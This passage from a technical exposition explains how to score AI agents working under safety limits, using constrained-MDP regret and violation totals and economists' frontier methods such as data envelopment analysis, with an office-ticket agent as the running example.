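The best policy with two risky acts an hour closes 8.67 tickets, so the agent falls 0.17 short of the best possible at its own level of risk. This regret cannot be negative, because the agent's own policy is included in the comparison. Regret against the restricted best can be negative only if the agent's policy lies outside the feasible set. For a real agent, the restricted best is usually an estimate. If an agent appears to beat it with no recorded violations, and chance cannot explain the difference, either the estimate is too low or the evaluator has missed some violations.

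### Charging for violations

The evaluator can correct negative regret by charging the agent for each unit of violation at the shadow price λ:

$$\text{price-adjusted regret}=V^*(d)-R(\pi)+\lambda\,[\,C(\pi)-d\,]_+ .$$

The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise, so an agent that complies is not penalized and gets no credit for unused budget. The rule in condition B is at a kink where any price from ⅔ to 3 is valid, as "The price of tightening a rule" explains, and the choice of price matters a great deal.

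| Charge per excess risky act | Tickets after the charge | Price-adjusted regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.5 | −0.5 |
| ⅔ | 7.83 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

An agent that exceeds the limit has in effect loosened it, which gains ⅔ of a ticket per extra risky act, so that is the right amount to subtract for each act over the limit. This adjustment gives the same regret, 0.17, as comparing the agent with the best policy at its own level of risk. The two methods agree because V\* is a straight line between one and four risky acts an hour. Above four, they give different results. An agent that closes 10 tickets with five risky acts is doing as well as possible at its own level of risk, but the adjustment gives it a regret of 0.67 because it subtracts ⅔ of a ticket for the fifth act, which gained nothing.

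A penalty of 3, the loss from tightening the limit, takes away much more than the extra act could have gained. It may be reasonable if the company thinks a risky act does that much harm. An evaluator cannot infer the company's preferred penalty from the limit alone, since any value from ⅔ to 3 would justify that limit. If the company values the harm at one ticket, the adjusted regret is 0.5. Without such a valuation, the evaluator should report both 0.17 and 2.5, along with the violation.

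A more serious weakness is that the adjustment removes only what the *best* policy could gain from a violation, and a real agent may gain more. The company's agent closes 6 tickets an hour when it complies. If one extra risky act raises that to 8.5, a charge of ⅔ offsets less than a third of the 2.5-ticket gain. The agent's adjusted regret falls from 2 to 0.17, so breaking the rule still improves its score. For this agent, the charge would have to be at least 2.5 to remove the incentive.

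### Adding up over many episodes

An agent that learns changes its policy as it goes, so theorists add up its regret and violation over a series of episodes. Efroni and colleagues define the totals in two ways. In the notation used here, with π_k as the policy in episode k of K, the *signed* totals are

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V^*(d)-R(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \mathrm{Viol}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(C(\pi_k)-d\big),$$

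and the *positive-part* totals are

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V^*(d)-R(\pi_k)\big]_+,\qquad \mathrm{Viol}_+(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+ .$$

Later papers call these weak and strong regret and violation. When there are several limits, Efroni and colleagues report the largest total violation of any single limit.

Suppose the office agent has a budget of one risky act an hour, and commits two in the first hour and none in the second. Its signed violation is (2 − 1) + (0 − 1) = 0, so it appears to have complied. Its positive-part violation is 1 + 0 = 1. The unused budget in the second hour does not undo the risk to customers' accounts in the first.

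Positive and negative regret can also cancel. In the training run from the previous section, with a budget of 0.5, the agent keeps switching between the standard and careful procedures. The restricted best of 6.5 lies midway between their results, so the agent's regret alternates between −1.5 and 1.5, and its excess risk between 0.5 and −0.5. Over 1,000 hours, both signed totals are zero, but the positive-part totals are 750 tickets of regret and 250 risky acts over budget.

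A low positive-part regret doesn't prove good behaviour either. An agent that always uses the fast procedure in condition B has a positive-part regret of zero, because it beats the restricted best every hour, but its positive-part violation grows by three risky acts an hour. Positive-part regret gives no credit for beating the restricted best, but it doesn't penalise violations, so a reader needs both totals.

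The appropriate total depends on the kind of harm. Signed violation makes sense for something like an advertising budget, where underspending on Monday offsets overspending on Tuesday, but not for crashes. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't undo hitting a wall in the previous one. They also mention combining positive-part violation with signed regret for practical use. This suits the office, where closing a ticket on Tuesday can make up for missing one on Monday, but a second risky act cannot be undone.

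Even the positive-part totals allow cancellation within an episode, because R and C are averages for a whole policy. Suppose the company treats each two-hour shift as one episode and sets a budget of 0.5 an hour. An agent complies if it uses the standard procedure for one hour and the careful procedure for the next. It also complies if it tosses a coin at the start of each hour to choose between them. If the company instead treats each hour as an episode, the agent that alternates breaks the rule half the time. The expected number of risky acts is the same in all three cases. An evaluator should therefore fix the length of an episode before the test and match it to the period over which the harm can average out.

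### What learning algorithms can guarantee

An agent that starts without knowing its environment will have some regret and usually some constraint violation. Theorists study how quickly the totals grow with the number of episodes, K. If they grow more slowly than K, the average per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, if a bound on total regret is proportional to √K, the bound is only ten times as large after a hundred times as many episodes.

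In 2020, Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms that learn in an environment with finitely many states and actions, without knowing its rewards, risks or transition probabilities. Before each episode, two of them solve a linear programme to find the best policy under optimistic estimates, with rewards as high and risks as low as the data plausibly allow. They then follow that policy. Both have √K bounds on positive-part regret and positive-part violation, assuming only that some policy complies. But the linear programmes require a great deal of computation when there are many states.

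The other two algorithms use Lagrange multipliers. The *dual* method finds the best policy for the current multipliers at each update, while the *primal-dual* method improves the policy and the multipliers together in small steps. Both need less computation, but their √K bounds cover only the signed totals. Both also assume Slater's condition, which requires a policy that satisfies every limit with room to spare. Efroni and colleagues believed that the weaker guarantee came from the optimisation method rather than from their proof. They left open whether a method of this kind could have a positive-part guarantee.

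*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gives a partial answer. Its dual algorithm achieves √K for both positive-part totals, but the agent must be given a strictly feasible policy and the margin by which that policy stays under the limits. The agent follows this policy for an initial period, which is longer when the margin is small, and then begins to explore. Having such a policy is realistic for a racing car that can stay on the track by driving very slowly, or for an office agent that has the careful procedure.

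In 2024, Müller and colleagues gave the first positive answer for a primal-dual algorithm. They add a reward for acting randomly and a penalty on large multipliers, which together reduce the swings between overcautious and unsafe policies. Strict feasibility is still necessary, but the agent no longer needs to be given a safe policy. The bound on both positive-part totals is proportional to K^0.93, so it grows about 72-fold when the number of episodes grows 100-fold.

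Simulations by Müller and colleagues show how misleading the signed totals can be. In a random environment with five states and five actions, the standard primal-dual algorithm oscillated and repeatedly violated the constraint. Its signed regret was negative, and it scored better than the new algorithm on the signed measures but worse on the positive-part measures. The researchers chose the settings for these runs by experiment, since the settings from their theorem would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

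The exponent matters because a bound on positive-part violation also caps the number of episodes in which the agent can exceed its limit by a given amount. If the bound is exactly √K, for example, the total violation over 10,000 one-hour episodes is at most 100, so the agent can exceed its limit by 0.1 or more in at most 1,000 of them. If the bound is K^0.93, the total can reach about 5,250, so the agent could exceed its limit by 0.1 in every episode.

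Later in 2024, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, lowered the primal-dual bound to √K for both totals. Their algorithm sets each limit's multiplier to zero when the current policy appears to meet that limit, and to a fixed high value otherwise. They prove this value is high enough to prevent any policy from achieving a net gain by violating the limit. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, argue that such guarantees concern averages over training and may hide risks in the final policy.

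Zuo and colleagues accept more regret in return for less violation. Their algorithm aims below the limit by a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns. In the office example, an agent that aims for 0.9 risky acts an hour instead of 1 can overshoot by 0.1 without breaking the rule, but the best result it can aim for falls by 0.3 tickets. In their theorem, the total violation hardly grows with the number of episodes K, while the bound on regret is proportional to K^(5/6). In their experiments they multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical one was too conservative, so the results provide little evidence of how well the theorem's own settings would work.

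| Work | Method | Totals covered | Growth with K | Strictly feasible policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | Linear programming | Positive-part | √K | Not needed |
| Efroni and colleagues, 2020 | Dual and primal-dual | Signed | √K | Must exist |
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | Dual | Positive-part | √K | Agent must know it |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | Primal-dual | Positive-part | K^0.93 | Must exist |
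| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | Primal-dual | Positive-part | √K | Must exist |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | Primal-dual | Positive-part | K^(5/6) for regret, near-constant for violation | Must exist |

For each of these methods, a strictly feasible policy must exist, and someone must also know or guess the margin by which it stays under the limits, or a closely related number. The settings used in each theorem depend on that number. A ban leaves no margin, so the linear programming guarantee is the only one in the table that covers condition C.

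None of this gives a useful guarantee for a language-model agent. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the linear-programming bound is √(S·N·H⁴·K), where S is the number of states, N is the largest number of states that can follow any one action, H is the number of steps in an episode, and K is the number of episodes. With S, N and H all equal to 5, the bound is 125√K. Regret cannot exceed H per episode, so the bound becomes informative only after 625 episodes. With 1,000 states, any of which can follow any other, and 50 steps, it becomes informative only after 2.5 billion episodes. A language-model agent has vastly more states, because each state includes everything the agent has read so far. The accounting method, which keeps separate totals and allows no cancellation, still applies to such agents.

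### How negative regret can get

One result does carry over more directly. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, a paper from November 2026, prove that

$$V^*(d)-R(\pi)\;\ge\;-\lambda^*\,[\,C(\pi)-d\,]_+ .$$

A policy can beat the restricted best only by exceeding the limit, and then by at most the multiplier times the excess. In the office, where the multiplier is ⅔, one excess risky act allows the agent to beat the restricted best by at most 0.67 tickets. The agent that closes 8.5 tickets beats it by 0.5. Equivalently, price-adjusted regret is never negative when the multiplier is valid. The inequality follows from the straight line that touches the graph of V\* at d and never passes below it. It requires strict feasibility, and mixing two policies must also mix their goal values and risks. *Learning Infinite-Horizon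 Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) used the same kind of bound two months earlier for agents that run without separate episodes. There, the bound replaced the much weaker observation that total regret over T steps cannot be below −T.

Pandit and colleagues use the inequality to convert signed regret into positive-part regret:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_+(K)\;\le\;\mathrm{Reg}(K)+\lambda^*\,\mathrm{Viol}_+(K).$$

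For example, the agent that alternates between standard and careful has a signed regret of 0 and a positive-part violation of 0.5 over two hours. With a Lagrange multiplier of 3, the inequality limits its positive-part regret to 1.5 tickets, which is also the actual value. An evaluator who has only the signed regret from an old experiment can therefore still calculate an upper limit on how much positive and negative regret cancelled out, if the violations were recorded for each episode.

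The learning algorithm needs stronger assumptions than the inequality. It chooses one of several ready-made controllers for each episode, and that choice must not affect later episodes. Its class of prediction models must contain the true one, and it must be given the margin by which a strictly feasible policy stays under the limit. In the main version, the limit applies to an average over situations, which must be drawn independently from a known distribution. Another version allows situations in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but requires a policy that stays under the limit by that margin in every situation. With accurate enough predictions, both positive-part totals grow roughly as the square root of the number of episodes.

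Pandit and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated drone and a simulated building. On the drone task, the two comparison methods had lower positive-part regret early on, while they were exceeding the limit on overshooting the target height. By the end, their regret was 94 and 88, compared with 57 for the algorithm. Across the two tasks, their violations were six to nine times as large as the algorithm's.

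A further test capped the charge for violations at 0.1, below the true multiplier. On the building task, where the learner chooses thermostat schedules to save energy, the true multiplier was 0.31. Discomfort settled at about 29 units a day, above the limit of 10. The energy loss was 0.057, well below the 0.099 of the best policy that complied, so the run would look excellent if judged on energy alone. In the paper's scaled units, the inequality allows an advantage over that policy of at most about 0.065 for that much excess discomfort, and the actual advantage was 0.042.

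To apply the inequality to a new agent, an evaluator needs a value for the multiplier. One safe policy is enough to calculate an upper bound, but that bound can be far above the true value. When Pandit and colleagues tightened the drone's limit to 0.5 cm, the true multiplier was about 6, while the bound calculated from the safety margin was about 350. An evaluator who relied on the margin alone would overstate the possible gain from each unit of violation almost sixtyfold. To get a useful figure, the evaluator needs to estimate the best attainable results at levels of risk close to the limit.

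## Scoring an agent against a frontier

The company can calculate the restricted best for its office agent because it knows what each of the three procedures achieves. Nobody knows that much about a real language-model agent, but an evaluator can test several agents on the same tasks and use the best results to estimate what is attainable. Michael Farrell, a Cambridge economist, worked out a rigorous version of this idea for businesses in 1957. In *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004) call it his most lasting achievement.

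Farrell distinguished two kinds of efficiency. A producer is technically efficient if it cannot cut any input without producing less, and price efficient if its mix of inputs is the cheapest at current prices. An agent that relies on many minutes of human checking may waste none of that time and still be price inefficient, if a little extra computation could replace most of the checking. Technical efficiency is more useful for studying safety rules, because risky acts have no market price.

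### Data envelopment analysis

In *Measuring the efficiency of decision making units* (1978), Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes turned Farrell's idea into a method that became known as *data envelopment analysis*. They meant it for non-profit bodies, whose results have no market prices either. It compares each producer with the best mixture of the producers in the data.

Suppose the company tests three agents under condition B, which allows one risky act an hour, and all three comply.

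| Agent | Computing cost (dollars per hour) | Tickets closed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 2 | 3.2 |
| The company's | 4 | 6 |
| Strong | 4 | 7.2 |

To score one agent, with input x₀ and output y₀, the evaluator solves a linear programme:

$$\max_{\eta,\,z}\ \eta\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j z_jx_j\le x_0,\quad \sum_j z_jy_j\ge \eta\,y_0,\quad \sum_j z_j=1,\quad z_j\ge 0 .$$

- The number η is the factor by which the agent's output could grow, and the programme looks for the largest one.
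- The weights z_j define the comparison. A weight of 0.3 means that agent j does 30% of the work.
- The first constraint stops the comparison from using more input than the agent under test.
- The second requires it to produce at least η times that agent's output.
- The weights add up to one and cannot be negative, so they are shares of a whole.

The best comparison for the company's agent is the strong agent alone, which closes 7.2 tickets instead of 6 for the same four dollars. So η = 7.2/6 = 1.2, and the efficiency score is 1/η, or 0.83.

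This is the *output-oriented* version, which measures how much more work the agent could do with the same resources. The *input-oriented* version measures how far the agent could cut its resources while doing the same work. Its programme finds the smallest factor θ for which the comparison closes at least 6 tickets for at most 4θ dollars. Giving 30% of the work to the cheap agent and 70% to the strong one closes exactly 6 tickets for $3.40, so the score is 3.40/4 = 0.85. A company with a fixed computing budget would want the output-oriented score, while one with a fixed queue of tickets would want the input-oriented one.

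The two scores differ because the weights must add up to one. *Conventional and Fuzzy Data Envelopment Analysis with deaR* (Bolós, Benítez and Coll-Serrano, 2022), a guide to a software package, explains that dropping this condition means assuming *constant returns to scale*, where any agent's inputs and outputs can grow or shrink in the same proportion. The strong agent could then work for five-sixths of each hour and close 6 tickets for $3.33, and both scores would be 0.83. Keeping the condition allows for *variable returns to scale*.

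An agent can score 1 and still be wasteful. An agent that closed 7.2 tickets for five dollars would have an output-oriented score of 1, because no mixture closes more, even though the strong agent closes the same number for four dollars. Bolós and colleagues describe a second linear programme that finds this waste, known as *slack*. Assuming variable returns can also make an agent's score too high. The cheap agent has an input-oriented score of 1 however few tickets it closes, because no mixture of the three costs less than two dollars.

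### Estimated frontiers are usually too low

In condition B the true restricted best is 8 tickets. The company's agent closes 6, so its efficiency within the rule is 6/8, or 0.75, and its regret is 2 tickets. Measured against the estimated frontier, its efficiency is 0.83 and its regret is 1.2 tickets. The strong agent gets a perfect score against the estimated frontier, although it closes only 90% of the tickets that could be closed within the rule.

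Without measurement error, the estimated frontier cannot be above the true one, because every tested agent that complies belongs to the feasible set, as does every mixture of them if the company can divide its tickets among agents. Testing more agents can only raise the estimated frontier or leave it unchanged, so the other agents' scores can fall but not rise. If the results of complying agents were spread evenly between 4.8 and 8 tickets, the best of three would average 7.2 and the best of fifteen 7.8.

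A larger sample doesn't correct for a weakness that all the agents share. If every agent reads the rule too cautiously and leaves most of its risk budget unused, the frontier will be too low and all of them will look better than they are. This could realistically happen when most of the agents in a test run on a few similar models.

The effect on the rule cost is harder to predict, because the rule cost is the difference between two estimated frontiers. The true rule cost is 2, but the estimate is 9 − 7.2 = 1.8 if the best tested agent in condition A closes 9 tickets, and 2.3 if it closes 9.5.

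Simar and Wilson's 1998 bootstrap method, which is included in the package that Bolós and colleagues describe, estimates the bias by generating artificial samples from the data and measuring how far the frontier moves between them. With only three agents, though, there is almost nothing to resample. Where possible, it is better to add a reference point that doesn't depend on the agents, such as a skilled person's performance under the same rule or a task optimum that the evaluator can calculate.

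### Separating luck from inefficiency

Measurement error can push the frontier too high. If the strong agent happens to get easy tickets and closes 8.4 an hour during the test, the company's agent scores 0.71, which is below its true efficiency. Data envelopment analysis is especially sensitive to this kind of luck because the frontier depends on the most extreme results.

*Stochastic frontier analysis*, which Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced in 1977, allows for chance explicitly. A common form is

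$$\ln y_i=\ln f(x_i)+v_i-u_i,\qquad u_i\ge 0,$$

where f is the frontier, v_i is luck, which can be good or bad, and u_i is inefficiency, which can only lower the result. Suppose the frontier at four dollars is 8 tickets and the company's agent closes 6. The shortfall in logarithms is 0.29. If bad luck accounts for 0.05 of it, inefficiency accounts for the other 0.24, and the agent's efficiency is e^(−0.24), or about 0.79.

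The evaluator cannot observe v and u separately, so they have to be inferred from results across many agents. Evaluators usually assume that luck follows a symmetric bell curve and inefficiency follows half of one. Under these assumptions, a long tail of poor results suggests inefficiency, while a symmetric spread suggests luck. The evaluator must also choose a formula for f, and errors from a wrong choice can look like luck or inefficiency. For example, a smooth curve cannot follow the kink in V\* at one risky act an hour, so agents near the kink would appear more efficient or luckier than they are.

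Economists need these assumptions because they often observe a firm only once a year, but an agent evaluator can usually repeat the test. If hourly results vary with a standard deviation of 2 tickets, the average over 100 independent hours has a standard error of 0.2 tickets. With a handful of agents and many runs of each, averaging is safer than assuming a bell curve. Stochastic frontiers make more sense for a leaderboard with hundreds of agents and a few runs of each.

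### Violations as an unwanted output

An agent that breaks the rule can distort the other agents' scores. If a fourth agent closes 9 tickets an hour with three risky acts, and the evaluator counts only tickets, the score of the company's agent falls from 0.83 to 0.67. Economists have the same problem when they score factories that produce pollution along with goods. *Endogenous Aggregation of Multiple Data Envelopment Analysis Scores for Large Data Sets* (2025) lists several remedies, including converting the unwanted output into a wanted one (which can bias the results), treating it as an input, and restricting how it can fall.

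Under *strong disposability*, also called free disposability, a producer can eliminate an unwanted output without giving up any wanted output. If the office agent can close 10 tickets with four risky acts, it could also close 10 with none. Under *weak disposability*, a producer can reduce both outputs in the same proportion, but may be unable to reduce the unwanted one alone. By working half the time, the agent could close 5 tickets with two risky acts. Only under weak disposability can a rule limiting risky acts reduce the number of tickets the agent is able to close.

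*Estimating Pollution Abatement Costs* (Färe, Grosskopf and Pasurka, 2003) also assumes *null-jointness*, which means that a producer with no unwanted output has no wanted output either. This is reasonable for a coal-fired power plant but false for the office, where the careful procedure closes 5 tickets with no risky acts. An evaluator who assumed it there would have to exclude the only procedure that complies with a ban.

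To build weak disposability into the linear programme, the evaluator requires the comparison to have exactly the same amount of risk as the agent under test. With variable returns this is not enough, as *Data Envelopment Analysis models with imperfect knowledge of input and output values* (2021) points out in a study of Portuguese hospitals. The programme also needs *abatement factors*, numbers between 0 and 1 that scale activity down. Kuosmanen (2005), in *Weak Disposability in Nonparametric Production Analysis with Undesirable Outputs*, noticed that the usual formulation unintentionally applies the same factor to every firm, although it is normally cheaper to cut pollution where cutting loses least. Suppose one agent works carefully, another works fast, and they share the tickets equally, with 7.5 closed and two risky acts an hour. Halving the risk by halving both agents' work loses 3.75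 tickets, but halving only the fast agent's work loses 2.5. (Moving half of the fast agent's work to the careful one loses just 1.25, because the office has a risk-free procedure to switch to.)

A score also has to combine a shortage of tickets with an excess of risk. The *directional distance function* does this by moving the agent in a chosen direction until it reaches the frontier:

$$D(y,b)=\max\{\beta:\ (y+\beta g_y,\ b-\beta g_b)\ \text{is attainable}\}.$$

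Here y is tickets, b is risky acts, and g_y and g_b set how much of each the agent gains or sheds per step. Take an agent that closes 6 tickets with two risky acts, and let it gain tickets and shed risky acts one for one. After β steps it has 6 + β tickets and 2 − β risky acts. Where the budget is below one risky act, the frontier is 5 + 3b, so the agent reaches it when

$$6+\beta=5+3(2-\beta),$$

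which gives β = 1.25. The target is 7.25 tickets with 0.75 risky acts. Other directions lead to quite different targets.

| Direction | Tickets gained | Risky acts shed | Target | Within condition B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tickets only | 2.67 | 0 | 8.67 tickets, 2 acts | No |
| Less risk only | 0 | 1.67 | 6 tickets, 0.33 acts | Yes |
| One for one | 1.25 | 1.25 | 7.25 tickets, 0.75 acts | Yes |
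| Equal percentages | 2.18 | 0.73 | 8.18 tickets, 1.27 acts | No |

The one-for-one direction, like a shadow price, depends on the choice of units. Equal percentages avoid this problem, but here they lead to a target that breaks the rule unless the evaluator also requires the target to stay within the budget. The evaluator still has to report violations separately, because the fast procedure is on the frontier and so has a distance of zero despite its violations.

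### What pollution rules cost power plants

Färe and colleagues used two frontiers to estimate how much electricity output American power plants lost because of pollution rules. They built the *regulated* frontier under weak disposability, holding each plant's emissions at their observed level. They built the *unregulated* frontier under free disposability, so a plant can be compared with a point on the frontier that has higher emissions. The distance from a plant to the regulated frontier is the plant's own inefficiency, and the gap between the two frontiers is the output lost to regulation.

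For an office agent that uses its full budget in condition B, the distance to the regulated frontier is its regret, and the gap between the frontiers is the rule cost. But the evaluator now estimates both from observed results.

The study covered 111 mainly coal-fired plants in 1994 and 1995. The inputs were capital, employees and the heat content of the fuel, the wanted output was electricity, and the unwanted outputs were sulphur dioxide and fine particles. The estimated loss was 0.48% of output in 1994 and 0.97% in 1995, worth $125 million and $273 million. In surveys, the same plants reported spending $314 million in each year on collecting and disposing of pollutants.

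The totals for 1995 look fairly close, but the estimates for individual plants do not. The estimated cost was zero for 85 of the 111 plants, while ten plants accounted for $226 million of the total. The 19 plants that ran scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, reported 60% of the survey costs, yet only two of them had an estimated cost above zero.

Färe and colleagues give a convincing reason for some of these zeros. Power plants had been controlling pollution for decades, so the data contained no unregulated plants, and the "unregulated" frontier showed only what the least regulated plants could do. If a plant with a scrubber produced more electricity than any other plant with the same inputs, the estimated loss of output from its scrubber would be zero. The method can also err in the other direction. If plants could in fact discard pollution freely, those on the regulated frontier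 would be inefficient, and the method would wrongly attribute their poor results to regulation.

An evaluator who tested agents only in condition B would make the first mistake. No compliant agent could close more than 8 tickets, so if the best agent also used its full budget, the rule would appear not to reduce performance. The evaluator can avoid this by also testing agents in a simulated office with the rule switched off, which an economist studying power plants can't do.

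The gap between the frontiers can also change while the rule stays the same. *Technical change and pollution abatement costs* (Färe, Grosskopf and Pasurka, 2016) uses data on coal-fired plants from 1995 to 2005 to separate changes in abatement cost into the parts due to technology, inputs and emissions. Changes in rule cost for agents need to be broken down in a similar way. If a new model raised the fast procedure's output from 10 tickets to 12 and left the other procedures unchanged, condition B's rule cost would double from 2 to 4, even though agents that comply could still complete as many tickets as before.

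### Objections to weak disposability

*On modeling pollution-generating technologies* (Murty, Russell and Levkoff, 2012) argues that the common models imply unacceptable trade-offs between inputs, outputs and pollution. When a model treats pollution as an ordinary input, producers can substitute one input for another along the frontier. Such a model implies that a plant could make the same electricity with less pollution by burning more coal. *A commentary on "Performance measurement and joint production of intended and unintended outputs"* (Murty and Russell, 2021) calls this nonsensical.

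Similarly, Murty and Russell object to weak disposability mainly because models that assume it let a plant use more coal without polluting more. Its defenders say that cleaning up draws resources away from production, so goods and pollution fall together, and Murty and Russell accept this as a rough summary of what happens.

How much this matters for an agent depends on the input. Extra computation may well reduce risk, because the agent can use it to check its work, so a trade-off between computation and risky acts is plausible. Write access to customers' accounts is more like coal, because more of it can increase risk. A model that treats access as an ordinary input would assume that an agent with more of it can always resolve as many tickets, at the same risk, as an agent with less. That is true only if the unused access does no harm.

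Murty and colleagues propose *by-production*, which uses two frontiers. One gives the most output that the inputs allow, and the other gives the least pollution that the polluting inputs can generate. A feasible plan can't exceed the first or fall below the second.

Supporters of weak disposability have responded by extending it. According to Murty and Russell, newer models scale down pollution together with the inputs that cause it, so those inputs are no longer freely disposable. *Quantile estimation of CO2 marginal abatement cost across emission-generating technologies* (2025) describes another approach, which adds the conservation of mass and energy to the directional distance function. Material that enters a plant and doesn't leave in the product must then leave as pollution. No conservation law applies to risky acts, so this refinement has no obvious counterpart for agents.

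By-production has critics too. *Modélisation non-paramétrique de technologies polluantes*, a 2016 working paper, adds constraints that tie the two frontiers together. Across 112 countries, by-production gave higher inefficiency scores without these constraints than with them. Separate frontiers can also exaggerate inefficiency in the office, where all three procedures use the same input, an hour of the agent's time. The most tickets possible in an hour is 10 and the fewest risky acts is zero, so the evaluator would judge an agent against 10 tickets with no risky acts, which no policy can achieve. The evaluator could fix this by recording the time the agent spends on second checks, which links tickets to risk. Without such records, a single frontier for tickets and risky acts is the better choice for the office, provided the agents have the same access to accounts.

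### Frontier studies of AI systems

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI, mostly to compare performance with cost.

| Study | Inputs | Output | Safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource use of language models, 2025 | Energy per query, data-centre overhead, two measures of water use, carbon intensity | Index of reasoning, mathematics and coding scores | None |
| Coding agent, 2026 | Dollars per problem | Share of problems solved | None |
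| Cost-of-pass, 2025 | Dollars per attempt | Correct answer | None |

*How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues, 2025) estimated the environmental footprint of 30 language models and scored 27 of them with data envelopment analysis. It used *cross-efficiency*, which scores each model with the weights on inputs and outputs that give it the highest score, and also with the weights that favour its competitors. The standard method uses only the first set of weights. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 0.886, and DeepSeek-R1 came last with 0.058. Newer models have since replaced both.

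These scores measure data centres as much as models. Four of the five inputs describe where a model runs, and the energy figure already includes data-centre overhead, which is also a separate input. DeepSeek's models might therefore score much better on another company's machines. The study also treats carbon intensity as an input, so it uses the approach that Murty and colleagues criticise.

*CP-AGENT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding agent for programming contests and compares it with other agents that use the same underlying model. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat, the agent solved 48.5% of problems at $0.035 each, while the model alone solved 25.8% at $0.002 each. The paper reports that, under variable returns to scale, the agent lies on the frontier for all three models tested. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the agent solved the largest share of problems in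 each of the three groups, and under variable returns the producer with the highest output is on the frontier regardless of cost. The paper also estimates the risk that the agent accepts an incorrect program, but doesn't include that risk in the frontier.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) builds on Farrell more directly. It divides the cost of an attempt by its probability of success. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average. The frontier is the lowest such cost among the available models and a human expert, whom the paper assumes to be almost always right. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the frontier cost of solving complex quantitative problems halved every few months.

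Including a human expert gives the frontier a reference point outside the set of models, which limits the bias from testing too few of them. But Erol and colleagues find the cheapest option for each problem and then average over problems, so a user would have to know in advance which model suits each problem to reach that frontier. Dividing cost by the success rate also assumes that the user can recognise a correct answer and keep trying until one appears.

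Repeated attempts are harder to justify when an agent can do damage. An agent that succeeds one time in four and averages 0.1 risky acts per attempt commits, on average, 0.4 risky acts for every task it completes. Cost-of-pass does not account for these acts.

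## Comparing agents that work under different rules

Suppose a rival company bans risky acts altogether. Its agent closes 4.8 of a possible 5 tickets an hour, so its efficiency within the rule is 0.96. In condition B, the first company's agent closes 6 of a possible 8 and scores only 0.75. These scores don't show that the rival's agent is much better, because the first company's agent closes 4.5 tickets an hour under the ban in condition C and scores 0.9. Most of the gap comes from the difference between the rules. Comparing ticket counts is no fairer, since even a perfect agent could close only 5 an hour under a ban.

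O'Donnell, Rao and Battese (2008), in *Metafrontier frameworks for the study of firm-level efficiencies and technology ratios*, make the same point about universities. A Canadian university's score against the Canadian frontier is not comparable with an Australian university's score against the Australian frontier, unless the two frontiers are identical, because each score is a fraction of what is attainable locally. The remedy is to measure all producers against one common frontier, and then work out how much of each shortfall comes from the producer and how much from the conditions it works under.

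### Programmes and their managers

Charnes, Cooper and Rhodes introduced data envelopment analysis in 1978 and soon applied it to a problem of this kind in American schools. Program Follow Through was a large experiment that gave disadvantaged children specially designed teaching from kindergarten to third grade. Simply comparing its schools with others would have mixed the quality of the programme with the quality of its local managers. *Evaluating Program and Managerial Efficiency* (1981) separated the two. The abstract of their earlier report, *A Data Envelopment Analysis Approach to Evaluation of the Program Follow Through*, defines programmes as constraints under which managers operate, which is close to the meaning of "rules" here.

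Charnes and Cooper (1979), in *Auditing and Accounting for Program Efficiency and Management Efficiency in Not-for-Profit Entities*, explain the method with data from 49 Follow Through sites and 21 comparison sites. The outputs were reading scores, mathematics scores and a measure of self-esteem. The inputs were the mothers' education, the family's highest occupation, parents' visits to the school, the time parents spent with children on schoolwork, and the number of teachers. The calculation has three steps:

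1. Score each site against the best sites in its own programme. This gives its *managerial efficiency*.
2. Replace each site's results with those it would have had on its own programme's frontier.
3. Draw a common frontier around the adjusted sites from both programmes, and score them again. Bad management can no longer explain a shortfall, so what remains measures *programme efficiency*.

Site 1, in Follow Through, scored 1.00 in the first step and 0.92 in the third. Its managers did as well as any in the programme, but the programme itself reduced the site's efficiency by 8%. Site 70, in the comparison group, scored 0.94 in the first step and 1.00 in the third, so its whole shortfall was due to its management. Charnes and Cooper interpret the third-step scores as the potential gain from removing a programme's "rules and requirements".

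The two groups had similar proportions of sites with perfect managerial scores. On the common frontier, about 20 of the 49 Follow Through sites scored below 1, compared with two of the 21 other sites, and Charnes and Cooper concluded that Follow Through was the less efficient programme. The 1981 abstract contains only the weaker conclusion that the data did not confirm the programme's claimed superiority. The difference in sample size probably doesn't explain the result. An estimated frontier tends to be too low when there are few producers, which should have put the smaller comparison group at a disadvantage.

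The choice of inputs is a bigger worry. Parents' visits count as a resource, so a programme that brought more parents into school would look less efficient. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, also found problems in the experiment's initial design and implementation.

Charnes and Cooper also warn that the better programme on the frontier may not be the better one in practice. Suppose agents can close up to 8 tickets an hour under one safety rule but typically close 5, while under another they can close up to 7 and typically close 6. A company should choose the first rule if it can train its agents to work near the frontier, and the second if it has to take agents as they are. Charnes and Cooper call the forecast for well-run producers a "control prediction", because it holds only if someone can bring about the efficient behaviour it assumes.

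### One frontier for every group

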